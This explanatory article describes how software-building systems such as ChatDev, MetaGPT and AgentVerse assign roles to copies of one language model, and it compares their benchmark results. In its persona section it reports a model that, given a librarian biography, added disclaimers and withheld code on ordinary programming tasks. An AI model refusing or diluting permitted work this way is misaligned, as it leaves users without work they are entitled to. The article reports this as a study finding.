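# Role adherence and role violations in software companies built from copies of one language model

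## What is a software company built from one language model?

A software company built from one language model is a computer program in which several copies of the same model hold different jobs and write software together. One copy acts as chief executive, another as programmer, and others as reviewer and tester. A person types a request such as "develop a Gomoku game" (Gomoku is a five-in-a-row board game). The copies then discuss the request, write and check the code, and return a program without further human involvement. The Gomoku example comes from *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which describes one of the best-known companies of this kind.

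The early systems appeared between March and August 2023. In March, *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) put two copies of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo in conversation. One gave instructions as, for example, a stock trader, and the other carried them out as a Python programmer. ChatDev followed in July, with a staff that ranged from chief executive to tester. In August, *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) had five employees pass documents to one another instead of chatting, and *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) made one agent a recruiter that writes the other agents' job descriptions.

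### One set of weights, several jobs

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation uses billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous body of writing, and ordinary use afterwards does not change them.

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt p, returns an answer a, and retains nothing for the next call. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation only because the software around the model sends the earlier messages again with each new one. The model's context is all the text it receives as input for its next message.

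This is why one model can fill every post in a company. A role prompt is a standing instruction that names a job and describes how to do it. Usually it takes the form of a system message, which the surrounding software places ahead of the conversation. Qian and colleagues give the recipe for two of ChatDev's employees in one line each:

instructor = ρ(LLM, instructor's prompt)

assistant = ρ(LLM, assistant's prompt)

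Here ρ stands for assigning a system message. Both lines use the same large language model (LLM), so the chief executive and the programmer differ only in the text the model receives. The model learned from the writing of both executives and programmers during training, and the system message makes it more likely to write like one or the other.

"Copy" is used loosely here to mean one running use of the model, since a single machine can hold the weights once and generate replies for the executive and the programmer in turn. An agent is a copy with a role prompt, a record of its conversation and often some tools, such as the ability to run code. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent similarly, with the prompt as its initial state, the conversation so far as its current state, and its use of tools as its action.

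Basu, Haraldsson and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming*, ran nearly the smallest possible company, with a designer, a programmer and one request: "Write a mathematical game of Fibonacci". One role prompt opened with "You are a C programmer" and asked for code with "No comments or explanations." The other opened with "You are a C designer" and asked for design suggestions. In five of the twelve pairs they tried, both agents ran on the same model.

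When the model was Qwen 3, the copy with the designer's prompt generally proposed better designs and ways to reorganize the code, and the copy with the programmer's prompt wrote complete programs. A couple of sentences of instruction produced this division of labour, but it was incomplete because the designer usually included some code, which its prompt did not rule out.

### Role-based teams in 2026

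Current frameworks for AI software development still use job titles first given to older models. They usually divide the work among an analyst, a product manager, an architect, a developer and a reviewer or tester, according to *From Prompt to Process* (2026), which traces the idea to ChatDev and its contemporaries. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar list and adds a release manager. *OrgAgent* (2026) has a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a chief operating officer alongside the agents that draft and check answers. Anthropic's commercial programming tool, Claude Code, gained agent teams in early 2026. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes how a lead agent assigns work to teammates that run in parallel.

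Some builders use an ordinary program instead of a model to manage the agents. In the system that *Introducing Consort* (2026) presents, agents write tests and code, but a program with fixed stages moves the team from one step to the next and "cannot itself be talked into skipping a step". Other builders put people in charge. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes shared workspaces where humans set the strategy and the company's model, Claude, does the work.

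A team with roles can also combine different tools. *The Role Specialization Model (RSM)* (2026) gives each role to a different commercial or open-source tool, chosen for what that tool does well. If the reviewer and the programmer behave differently in such a team, the tools themselves may be the reason. Differences between copies of one model can't be explained this way, so copies are better for studying what a role does.

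### When an agent leaves its role

Role adherence means doing the work the role prompt sets and keeping to its limits, whether or not the resulting program works. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, the Qwen 3 pair kept its roles well and all of its C code compiled, but it never produced a correct Fibonacci game. Two copies of another model, DeepSeek-R1, blurred their roles until the programmer was echoing the designer's text, yet they were the only pair of the twelve to have a correct solution from the first exchange to the last. The experiment used one open-ended task, run twice per pair, and models much weaker than the best of 2026, so it supports no general rule about whether keeping roles helps or hurts. But it does show that a working program is poor evidence that the agents kept their roles.

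A role violation is any departure from the assigned role. The most careful definitions come from Cemri and colleagues, who built a taxonomy of 14 failure types from about 150 traces, which are full written records of single runs and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Their category "disobey role specification", here called role disobedience, covers an agent that does not keep to the responsibilities and constraints of its role, "potentially leading to an agent behaving like another". Their example is a ChatDev product officer that ended a discussion without the chief executive's agreement. Doing so exceeded the product officer's role, so it counts as disobedience even if the product officer never started acting as chief executive.

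In role flipping, two agents swap roles. Li and colleagues saw this in CAMEL, where the assistant, which was supposed to follow instructions, began giving them, and the agent that was supposed to be in charge followed them. The Gemma 3 pair in the Fibonacci experiment did much the same in 2026, when the designer and programmer swapped roles after a few turns. The taxonomy has no separate entry for flipping, which would fall under role disobedience.

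Whether an act is a violation depends on what the role prompt asks for. Li and colleagues advise that the assistant should not ask questions, since questions can start a role flip. In ChatDev, however, Qian and colleagues have the assistant ask its instructor about missing details before answering, which they call a deliberate "role reversal". It would therefore be a mistake to count every question from a subordinate in ChatDev as a violation.

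Ignored peer input occurs when an agent disregards or does not properly consider what another agent told it. An agent can do this while staying inside its own role, as when a programmer keeps programming and leaves the reviewer's bug report unanswered. An agent that weighs an objection and rejects it for a good reason has not ignored it. Deference can also do damage. Chen and colleagues found that agents running on GPT-3.5 sometimes started with the right answer to a mathematics problem and dropped it after another agent's mistaken criticism. About a tenth of the errors on that test arose this way.

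### What would count as a lasting difference

In a human company, programmers and testers are different people before they take their jobs, and the jobs change them further. They build up separate memories, skills, friendships and career interests, and a department can defend itself at the firm's expense. Copies of one model start without these differences. Would they still split into factions after holding different jobs for a while?

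The answer affects how far anyone can rely on such a company. Builders want agents to differ so that one can check another's work. *Introducing Consort* says that an agent that judges its own code "has every incentive to grade generously", and a separate reviewer is meant to be stricter. If that strictness comes only from a paragraph of instructions, a manager can change the reviewer's role by rewriting the paragraph. A deeper difference would make the reviewer harder to reassign, and perhaps harder to persuade when its department's habits hurt the product.

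Functional divergence is a difference in behaviour between copies that corresponds to their assigned jobs. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so even two copies with identical prompts will write different things. The difference between a programmer and a reviewer therefore counts as functional divergence only if it is larger than the difference between two programmers.

Such a difference could be stored in the role prompt, which is fixed text, or in the context that accumulates during a run. After a long run, the programmer's context holds code and error messages while the reviewer's holds lists of faults, and each copy continues the text it has. Notes that an agent saves to a file and reads back later also count as context, since they return to the model as text. Weights that all the agents share can explain why the model is able to play a reviewer, but not why one copy reviews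 and another programs. The weights could differ between agents only if someone trained a separate version for each job, and the agents would then no longer be copies.

Functional divergence is durable if it persists after someone removes, replaces or contradicts the role prompt. Three tests can show whether it persists and where it is located.

The removal test deletes an agent's role prompt in the middle of a run and keeps the conversation. If the reviewer goes on reviewing, the accumulated context is enough to keep it in its role. The test can mislead in CAMEL, where each agent's prompt names both jobs, so an agent without its own prompt still has a partner that addresses it as the programmer. A tester can avoid this by removing both prompts, or by giving the agent a neutral request without its partner involved.

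In the swap test, two agents exchange role prompts mid-run but keep their own conversation histories. The programmer then has a reviewer's instructions and a history of writing code. If it writes reviews, that would mean the prompt governs its behavior. If it keeps writing code, that would mean its history outweighs a prompt that contradicts it, which is stronger evidence that the role is durable than if the agent kept coding after its original prompt was only deleted. The likely outcome is a mixture, in which the agent writes reviews but rewrites more code than a reviewer normally does, so it should be compared with an agent that had the reviewer's prompt from the start.

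In the fresh-run test, a tester restarts the company with empty contexts, gives the former programmer and the former reviewer the same prompt, and looks for any carry-over from their old jobs. If the weights are unchanged and no notes were saved, there can be no carry-over, because both agents are the same model reading the same text. Nothing in the new run even identifies which copy used to be the programmer. The test can find carry-over only if the builder lets agents keep notes between runs or trains them separately for their jobs. Deleting the notes distinguishes these two cases, because it removes any difference caused by the notes but leaves any difference in the weights.

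## How do ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse turn one model into different employees?

In ChatDev, MetaGPT and AgentVerse, the role prompt defines only part of an agent's role. Ordinary program code controls which agent works on what, in which order and with what information, and the agent's behaviour depends on both the prompt and this code. To remove or swap a role, a tester therefore has to know where each part of it is defined.

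A request for a Gomoku game makes the three designs easy to compare. ChatDev and MetaGPT have both built one. AgentVerse's published software example is a calculator, but its prompts show how it would handle this request.

### ChatDev: a chain of conversations between two agents

ChatDev follows the waterfall model, in which each phase of a software project finishes before the next begins. The later version of the ChatDev paper has phases for design, coding and testing. The earlier version, *Communicative Agents for Software Development* (Qian, Cong and colleagues, 2023), also has a documentation phase. A fixed sequence called the chat chain divides each phase into subtasks and gives each subtask to two agents, an instructor and an assistant. The instructor directs the conversation, and the assistant proposes solutions and carries out the instructions. When they agree on a result, the program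 starts the next conversation.

Both agents are the same model with different system messages. In their experiments, Qian and colleagues ran every employee on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k at a temperature of 0.2, which keeps the output's randomness low.

Besides the job description, the system message sets out the task, the format for messages and the way to end the conversation. It also has rules against repeated instructions, empty replies and endless loops. ChatDev took this technique, called inception prompting, from CAMEL. The rules govern how the agents talk and would be much the same for any pair of employees.

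ChatDev's job descriptions are short. The chief executive's includes the words "My main responsibilities include being an active decision-maker on users' demands". The programmer's includes "I can write/create computer software or applications" and a list of languages from Python to PHP. The reviewer's and tester's descriptions open with sentences that differ by one word, then list what the employee can do. The descriptions of the programmer, reviewer and tester contain no prohibitions. The reviewer's lists the ability to "fix bugs", although ChatDev's workflow gives that job to the programmer. If a reviewer rewrote the code, its job description alone would hardly show that it had broken its role.

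The Gomoku run started with a request for a basic version of the game. The chief executive and the chief product officer first discussed what kind of product to build. Their instructions were to keep talking until they agreed, and then for either of them to send an end marker followed by the decision. They settled on a desktop application. The chief executive then asked the chief technology officer for a programming language, and the technology officer proposed Python with Pygame, a library for making games. The conversation ended with the end marker and the word "Python".

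When the program finds this marker, it takes the decision from the message that contains it. This method fails when the agents agree but omit the marker. That happened in a third conversation, which was meant to produce three imaginative ideas for the game. The agents came up with custom themes, avatars and special moves, then went on to discuss resources and milestones for a development team. ChatDev's fallback, which Qian and colleagues call self-reflection, opens a new chat, supplies the whole transcript and prompts the model to summarize what the agents concluded. Runs used this fallback 1.24 times on average.

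In the coding phase, the technology officer told the programmer to write the game in Python and to choose a suitable graphics library. The programmer chose tkinter. The earlier suggestion of Pygame seems not to have carried over, because only the word "Python" followed the end marker. (At the end, the programmer listed both libraries among the packages the game needed.) The art designer and the programmer then drew up a list of images, such as the board and the players' pieces. A separate image generator made the pictures, and the programmer added them to the game.

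The reviewer noticed that the functions for detecting a winner and for detecting a full board were still empty. It explained how to write them, and the programmer did so. When ChatDev ran the game, the Python interpreter stopped because the code used an undefined name, GomokuGame. The tester explained the error message and the programmer corrected the code. Both conversations used ChatDev's deliberate role reversal to get a precise diagnosis before the programmer changed anything. Finally, the programmer wrote the list of packages and the product officer wrote a user manual.

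#### When a conversation ends and what it leaves behind

ChatDev's agents only partly control when they stop. The early version allows at most five attempts at completing the code, five review conversations and five tests of the whole program. In the later version, a subtask ends after two unchanged versions of the code or ten rounds of conversation. Without such limits, the agents could go on for some time, since Qian and colleagues noticed that they sometimes kept thanking each other after making their decision.

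Within a conversation, ChatDev keeps a record of every exchange. If iₜ is the instructor's message in round t and aₜ is the assistant's reply, the record after t rounds is

Mₜ = ⟨(i₁, a₁), (i₂, a₂), …, (iₜ, aₜ)⟩

and the next two messages are

iₜ₊₁ = I(Mₜ, Sₜ)

aₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, iₜ₊₁, Sₜ)

where I and A are the instructor and the assistant, and Sₜ stands for the decisions reached so far. The instructor and the assistant therefore read the same conversation. Apart from the system message and the order of their turns, they have nothing to make them different.

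In the later version, short-term memory keeps this record of the dialogue within a phase, and only the solutions, such as the choice of language or the finished code, pass to the next phase. The early version also deletes old code from the record, so agents see only the latest code. This saves space and keeps them from returning to code they have already replaced.

It also means that different agents play "the programmer" over the course of a project. The one that talks to the tester has the current code and the same job description as the one that talked to the technology officer, but not the record of that earlier conversation. So a ChatDev employee has little chance to build up the long, one-sided history that might keep it in its role if someone removed the prompt.

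### MetaGPT: documents in place of conversation

Hong and colleagues think free conversation is a poor way to pass on work. Agents can waste turns on small talk (their example is "Have you had lunch?"), and information can change as one agent repeats it to another. In MetaGPT, the agents hand over documents and diagrams instead.

MetaGPT's company has a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality assurance (QA) engineer, who tests the code. Each role prompt gives the agent a name, a profile, a goal and constraints. The prompts also include standard operating procedures, which in a human company lay out the steps of a job and the standard its results have to meet. The architect agent, for example, gets instructions about what an architect's document must contain, as well as the job title.

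One of the requests in the tests by Hong and colleagues was for a Gomoku game in Python with a computer opponent at several levels of difficulty. They printed the documents for a different program, a small graphics tool, but the Gomoku project would go through the same steps:

1. The product manager writes a requirements document. It has goals, a comparison with competing products and user stories, which are short statements of what a user wants to do. One story might be that a beginner wants to choose an easier opponent.
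2. The architect turns the requirements into a technical design. This lists the files, the data structures and the interfaces between parts of the program, and a diagram shows which part calls which. For Gomoku, it would settle how the board passes a position to the computer opponent.
3. The project manager breaks the design into tasks, with a separate task for each file.
4. The engineer writes the files.
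5. The QA engineer writes unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of the code, and fixes the bugs it finds.

For the Gomoku request, a basic version of MetaGPT running on GPT-4 produced five code files totaling 215 lines and three documents totaling 270 lines. The run took about nine minutes and cost $1.27.

Many of the difficult questions are already settled in the documents the engineer receives. According to Hong and colleagues, an engineer who has the file structure and function definitions needs "only fundamental development skills". The engineer's behaviour is therefore a poor measure of its role prompt's effect, since a copy with a vague prompt, or none, might also produce the right file from a precise specification.

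#### The shared message pool

MetaGPT's agents publish their documents in a shared message pool instead of sending them to one colleague at a time. Each role subscribes to the kinds of messages relevant to its work. For example, the architect follows the product manager's requirements but doesn't need the QA engineer's reports. Subscriptions reduce clutter but don't secure the information, because any agent can retrieve it from the pool directly.

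The pool also sets the order of work. An agent starts only when all the documents it depends on have arrived, so the architect can't design the game before the product manager has described it. The architect's prompt therefore doesn't need an instruction to wait.

Roles also come with different tools, so the product manager can search the web and the engineer can run code. Limiting an agent's tools restricts it more firmly than a job description does. An agent that can't run code may write that it has tested the game, but it can't have done so.

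The first versions of MetaGPT relied on agents to find mistakes by reading the code, but the agents missed some. Hong and colleagues then had the engineer write and run unit tests. If a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and the existing code, and tries again up to three times. This made the engineer responsible for some of the testing. The QA engineer was already responsible for some of the repairs, so the two jobs overlap despite their separate titles.

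In the main version of MetaGPT, every project starts from scratch. Hong and colleagues also tried an extension in which agents learn from past projects. Each agent summarizes its feedback, stores the summary in long-term memory and uses it to rewrite the constraints in its own role prompt before the next project. Over several projects, an engineer and an architect could come to behave more differently from each other, though only because of their saved notes.

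### AgentVerse: a new cast for each task

ChatDev and MetaGPT use the same roles for every task, while AgentVerse writes its role descriptions after it receives the task. AgentVerse works in rounds of four stages each.

The first stage is recruitment. One agent, M_r, has the role of recruiter, and it turns a goal g into a group of experts:

M = M_r(g)

For coding tasks, the recruiter is told that it leads a group and must name experts "with diverse identity" in a numbered list of descriptions, without giving reasons. For Gomoku, it might list a game programmer, an interface designer and a specialist in game-playing algorithms. In the calculator project, the group included an interface designer and a software tester. The recruiter chooses the professions, but Chen and colleagues set the size of the group in advance. They allowed four agents for code completion and only two for mathematics,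 because extra reviewers in mathematics tended to add mistaken criticism.

In the second stage, the group makes a decision in one of two ways. In AgentVerse's horizontal structure, every agent contributes a proposal, and the system combines them, for instance by summarizing. In the vertical structure, which Chen and colleagues prefer for software, one agent is the solver and the others are reviewers. The solver writes a first version, a₀, and revises it in response to the reviewers' comments until they agree or the group reaches the revision limit. After k revisions, the group's decision is A = aₖ.

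The third stage carries out the decision, which changes the state of the environment from s_old to s_new:

s_new = T(s_old, A)

For Gomoku, this would mean running the game. In a code-completion test with GPT-4, Chen and colleagues added an agent at this stage to write unit tests, and the system ran the code against them.

In the fourth stage, evaluation, a person or another agent compares the result with the goal and returns written feedback, r = R(s_new, g). The evaluator for code completion is prompted as an experienced code reviewer and must give a score of 0 or 1 with advice. If the work isn't good enough, the feedback goes back to the recruitment stage and a new round begins.

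The recruiter can change the team at this stage. Suppose the first Gomoku game looks attractive but its computer opponent plays badly. The recruiter could replace the interface designer with a second expert on algorithms. The published recruiter prompt for tasks that use web tools has a slot for such suggestions, but the one for code completion does not. On the code completion test, a second team may therefore have differed from the first mainly by chance.

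#### How much a recruited role contains

In the code-completion prompts, very little text distinguishes one expert from another. Every reviewer receives the same template, and the recruiter's description fills a single blank after the words "You are". The solver's template doesn't have this blank, so the agent that writes the final code is given a task without being assigned a profession.

The rest of the reviewers' template also makes them more alike. It calls for criticism and a corrected solution, then requires the reply to contain only Python code. A security expert and an interface expert would both have to send back a complete program. They might focus on different faults, but they would do much the same work as each other and as the solver.

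AgentVerse can also divide work without dividing roles. For experiments in the video game Minecraft, Chen and colleagues skipped recruitment and gave every agent the same description, "an experienced Minecraft player". The agents discussed who should do what, and an additional agent extracted each player's assignment from the discussion. If one player gathered wood while another gathered leather, the difference came from their assignments, since their roles were identical. Agents in a software company usually receive a role and a task together, so differences between a programmer and a reviewer could also come from their tasks.

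### What holds each role in place

The three systems use similar means to keep an agent at its job, but they rely on them to different degrees.

| | ChatDev | MetaGPT | AgentVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Role prompt** | Job description written by the builders | Name, profile, goal, constraints and operating procedures | Description written by the recruiter for the task |
| **Required output** | Decision in a set format, or code | Document in the format for that role | Code or criticism, then a score from the evaluator |
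| **Order of work** | Fixed chain of two-agent conversations | Agent starts when its inputs have arrived | Fixed cycle of four stages |
| **Information** | Current conversation and earlier solutions | Messages to which the role subscribes | Task, latest solution and, for the solver, the reviewers' comments |

A role prompt is the weakest of these means, because the model can generate text that goes against it. For example, the ChatDev product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive's consent. In the Gomoku run, the instructions allowed either agent to send the end marker once both agreed, but the program looks for a message in the right format, which one agent can produce alone. The chief executive's authority existed only in the prompts until Cemri and colleagues changed the workflow so that the chief executive always had the final say. This change contributed to a 9.4% increase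 in the task success rate.

A required format narrows what an agent is likely to do. An architect agent that has to fill in a list of files and interfaces has less room for small talk than one that can reply in any form. But the format is itself partly imposed through prompting, and it can't guarantee good content, since a product manager agent can list the wrong requirements in the correct format.

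A fixed order of turns is much harder for an agent to break. The programmer in ChatDev can't skip the review, because ChatDev's code starts it automatically, but it may still disregard the reviewer's advice. Qian and colleagues found that the programmer's changes did not always follow the error messages from a test, which was one reason they had the tester explain the errors first.

Limiting an agent's information works differently, by withholding what it would need to do someone else's job. ChatDev's programmer can't easily reopen the argument over what kind of product to build, because it receives the decision without the discussion. But it may also miss something useful, as the Gomoku programmer apparently missed the suggestion to use Pygame.

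### The part that ordinary code plays

In the Gomoku run, ChatDev's chief executive took part in a few conversations about the product but did not manage the company. Before the customer typed the request, the chat chain had already determined that the technology officer would brief the programmer, that a review would come before a test, and when the programmer had tried often enough. The chief executive couldn't have cancelled the review or given the tester a different job.

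The builders also wrote some of the employees' lines. The published Gomoku transcript includes both prompts that Qian and colleagues designed and text that the model generated. The opening instructions read like templates with the choice of Python or a desktop application filled in. The technology officer's instruction to the programmer to reason step by step and lay out the main classes first probably came from a person's idea of good management.

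MetaGPT's program delivers the documents and makes each agent wait until its inputs are ready. AgentVerse leaves more to the model, which invents the professions and, through the evaluator, judges whether another round is necessary, but its builders fixed the number of experts, the four stages and the templates. In all three systems, a conventional program does most of the organizing, and the model produces the designs, code and criticism.

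This complicates the swap test. Suppose a tester exchanges the system messages of ChatDev's programmer and reviewer but leaves the chat chain unchanged. The program will still ask the agent in the programmer's position to modify the code and will still extract code from its reply, so the agent would probably write code despite its reviewer's description. An observer could mistake this for a programmer's habit that persisted after the prompt changed, when the agent was only answering the request. A fair test would have to exchange the positions too, or give both agents the same neutral request outside the chain.

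*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) classifies ChatDev and MetaGPT as static systems because both fix the roles and the structure of the work before it begins. It also describes the coordination rules in earlier frameworks as "implicit in role prompts". That is true of the limits on many individual jobs, such as whether a reviewer may rewrite code, but less true of the order of work, which ChatDev and MetaGPT set explicitly in their programs.

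Their own system, LATTE, gives a team one lead and several workers, who share a changing map of the tasks and their dependencies. In tests with five-agent teams on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, LATTE averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 34% for MetaGPT's five-role pipeline. The tasks were data analysis, debugging and extending an existing library, while MetaGPT's product manager and architect are meant to plan a new program from a short request. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to MetaGPT, but it suggests that a strict sequence of roles can hurt performance when the work doesn't fit it.

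LATTE is less strict than MetaGPT about who does which task but stricter about who may change the plan. A worker can propose a new task, claim an available one or mark its own as complete. Only the lead can assign a task to someone else, take one back from a slow worker or order an extra check. These permissions are built into the operations, so a worker that started to write like a manager still couldn't reassign another worker.

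## Do the assigned roles change the work?

ChatDev's programs became much worse when Qian and colleagues deleted the roles from its agents' system messages. With GPT-3.5, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 58%, and an overall quality score fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212. Nothing else they removed made as much difference. Even a version that kept the roles but stopped after the first draft of the code, with no review or testing, scored 0.2512.

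The quality score is the product of three other scores:

quality = completeness × executability × consistency

Completeness is the share of programs without placeholders, such as empty functions. Executability is the share that compile and run. Consistency measures how closely the code matches the request in meaning, by comparing numerical representations of the two.

| | With roles | Without roles |
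|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | 0.5600 | 0.5400 |
| **Executability** | 0.8800 | 0.5800 |
| **Consistency** | 0.8021 | 0.7385 |
| **Quality** | 0.3953 | 0.2212 |

Without roles, the three scores multiply to 0.2313, slightly more than the printed figure. Most of the decline comes from executability, which alone would have cut the quality score to about 0.26. None of the scores measures whether a program does everything the customer asked for, because Qian and colleagues didn't test individual functions.

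In the dialogues, a programmer whose role included a preference for graphical interfaces built programs with windows and buttons, while a programmer without the role wrote command-line programs. A reviewer described as a "careful reviewer for bug detection" was more likely to find faults. Without that description, the reviewer's comments stayed general and the programmer changed little. Executability fell without the roles, even though command-line programs are usually easier to get running than graphical ones, so the weaker reviews may explain much of the fall.

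### Adding agents to MetaGPT and AgentVerse

Hong and colleagues started with MetaGPT's engineer and added other roles. They used only two software tasks, apparently with GPT-4. People rated each program's executability from 1 (doesn't work) to 4 (flawless) and counted the manual corrections it needed, each of up to three lines.

| Agents | Executability | Corrections | Lines of code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
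| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | 83 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | 112 | $1.06 |
| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | 143 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | 205 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | 191 | $1.39 |

The engineer's programs didn't work when it was alone, and the full team's were flawless. But each average covers only two tasks, so one lucky program can change it a lot. Each new role also added a document and at least one more call to the model, so an engineer that wrote its own requirements and design before coding might have improved just as much. Hong and colleagues did not test this.

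Chen and colleagues came closer to such a comparison with AgentVerse. Their single agent kept the recruitment, execution and evaluation stages and differed from the full group only in having no other agents to discuss the solution with. They tested the single agent, the group and a plain agent that reasoned step by step on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. With GPT-4, the plain agent solved 83.5% of the problems, the single agent in AgentVerse 87.2% and the group 89.0%. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 73.8%, 74.4% and 75.6%. The group therefore solved three more problems than the single agent in AgentVerse with GPT-4 and two more with GPT-3.5.

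In mathematics, the group did slightly worse than the single agent on both models. But on ten tasks that required several tools, the group completed nine and a lone agent completed three. That lone agent had a different design, and in six of its seven failures it stopped before meeting all the task's criteria. An evaluator might have caught those six failures without a group of experts.

Scores like these don't always measure everything a group contributes. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 build a calculator, the group and the single agent both produced a working one. The group's version also had coloured buttons, keyboard input and better error handling, partly thanks to suggestions from the interface designer and the software tester.

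### Professional identity or instructions?

Removing ChatDev's roles took away both the agents' professional identities and advice about the work, such as a preference for graphical interfaces. An agent with no job title could follow that advice too, so the drop in quality might come from the missing advice.

Hong and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's score on HumanEval from 35.7% to 57.7% without assigning the model a profession. They added a system message with instructions to respond only with Python code and to write the full function. Much of the gain probably came from answers that the scoring program could now read, since the message included no advice on how to solve the problems.

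*REprompt* (2026) kept MetaGPT's job titles but replaced the prompts for the product manager, team leader and architect one at a time. People gave the software higher scores when the team leader or architect had the improved prompt. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) similarly concludes that a simple persona such as "software developer" probably doesn't improve code, but that one with a quality requirement, such as writing clean and simple code, can. However, Cheng (2026) found in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models* that more specific system prompts helped in some configurations and hurt in others.

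Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, came closest to isolating the effect of identity. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks with either a neutral system prompt or a biography of a fictional person. Maya was a senior engineer who liked structure, Ron was a startup engineer who kept things minimal, and Linnea was a research librarian. The biographies contained no instructions on how to write code. They ran each combination five times, which produced 480 answers.

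Claude's answers were 30% shorter with Ron's biography than with the neutral prompt, and 16% longer with Maya's. Ron's biography mentions that his code tends to be short, which may explain the shorter answers. Linnea's biography doesn't mention coding, but 55 of Claude's 60 answers as Linnea included a disclaimer, typically that she was a librarian and not a developer, and 12 contained no code. The average share of tests passed fell from 92% to 67%. GPT-5.5 received the same biography and wrote the code without any disclaimers.

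None of the biographies improved correctness on either model. The models already passed 92% and 97% of the tests with the neutral prompt, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an improvement. But the librarian result shows that an identity can change a model's behaviour without any instruction, though the effect depends on the model. A reviewer's job title might make one model less likely to write code and have no effect on another.

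Studies outside programming also give little reason to expect a professional title to improve answers. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, an expert persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. Adding irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered some scores by almost 30 percentage points, and this harm could exceed the benefit of expertise. MetaGPT gives its agents names, and Luz de Araujo and colleagues criticize its evaluation for having no control without personas.

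Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, found that expert personas did not reliably improve accuracy, and recommend task-specific instructions instead. They tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. But accuracy may be too narrow a measure of a role's effect. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares answers to the same task with and without a persona, and reports that personas improved role-related behaviour but reduced reliability. Its measures include the depth of expert content, invented real-world details and failures to follow strict instructions.

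Together, these studies suggest that ChatDev's roles helped mainly through the instructions they contained. Nobody has confirmed this for ChatDev, which would require testing a version with the same instructions but no job titles.

### Why ChatDev and MetaGPT each beat the other

Qian and colleagues report that ChatDev beats MetaGPT, and Hong and colleagues report the reverse. Both results can be correct, because the two groups used different tasks, models and measures.

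Qian and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on GPT-3.5 with requests from their own collection of 1,200. ChatDev scored 0.3953 for quality and MetaGPT scored 0.1523. Human judges who compared programs in pairs preferred ChatDev's 88% of the time. Hong and colleagues used seven tasks from their own collection of 70, and their human raters gave MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 for executability and ChatDev 2.25. MetaGPT's programs also needed fewer corrections, an average of 0.83 compared with 2.5 for ChatDev's.

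Both groups measure executability, but they define it differently. Qian and colleagues count the share of programs that compile and run, so a game with a broken scoring rule can pass, while Hong and colleagues use a person's rating of how well the program works. The choice of model may also have hurt MetaGPT in ChatDev's test, since MetaGPT's average rating on five tasks was 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5.

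Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, criticize both collections for their vague requests. For a dictionary program, "manage words" could mean editing entries or bookmarking them, so nobody can test whether the program does the right thing. Their benchmark has 46 web projects with 244 detailed requirements and 703 automated tests, which imitate a user's clicks and typing. A program meets a requirement only if it passes every test for that requirement.

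One study ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on six models and compared them with GPT-Engineer, which uses one agent to build the whole project, and with prompting the model directly. The table gives the percentage of requirements met.

| Model | Direct request | GPT-Engineer | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 44.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.0 | 50.8 | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.8 | 42.1 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
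| Qwen-Max | 43.3 | 49.6 | 43.9 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 70B | 35.8 | 42.1 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 22.4 | 24.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 |

ChatDev did better than GPT-Engineer with only one model, and better than a direct request with two. With GPT-4o, it cost about 19 cents per project, roughly twelve times as much as a direct request. One weakness was that ChatDev's programmer never saw the detailed requirements, which is a problem with how information moves through the company rather than with the programmer role itself.

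MetaGPT's near-zero scores are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues attribute them to communication failures that led to missing files, syntax errors and lost requirements. They also found that MetaGPT with GPT-4o solved only about half of HumanEval, although Hong and colleagues had reported 85.9% with the older GPT-4. The software and its setup probably explain this large gap better than the value of roles does.

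### Role-based teams against a single agent

Stronger models have reduced a team's advantage over a single agent. On HumanEval, Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT's 85.9% with a published score of 67% for GPT-4 alone, a lead of almost 19 points. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, reran several earlier comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the same benchmark, MetaGPT scored 93.2% and a single agent 90.2%.

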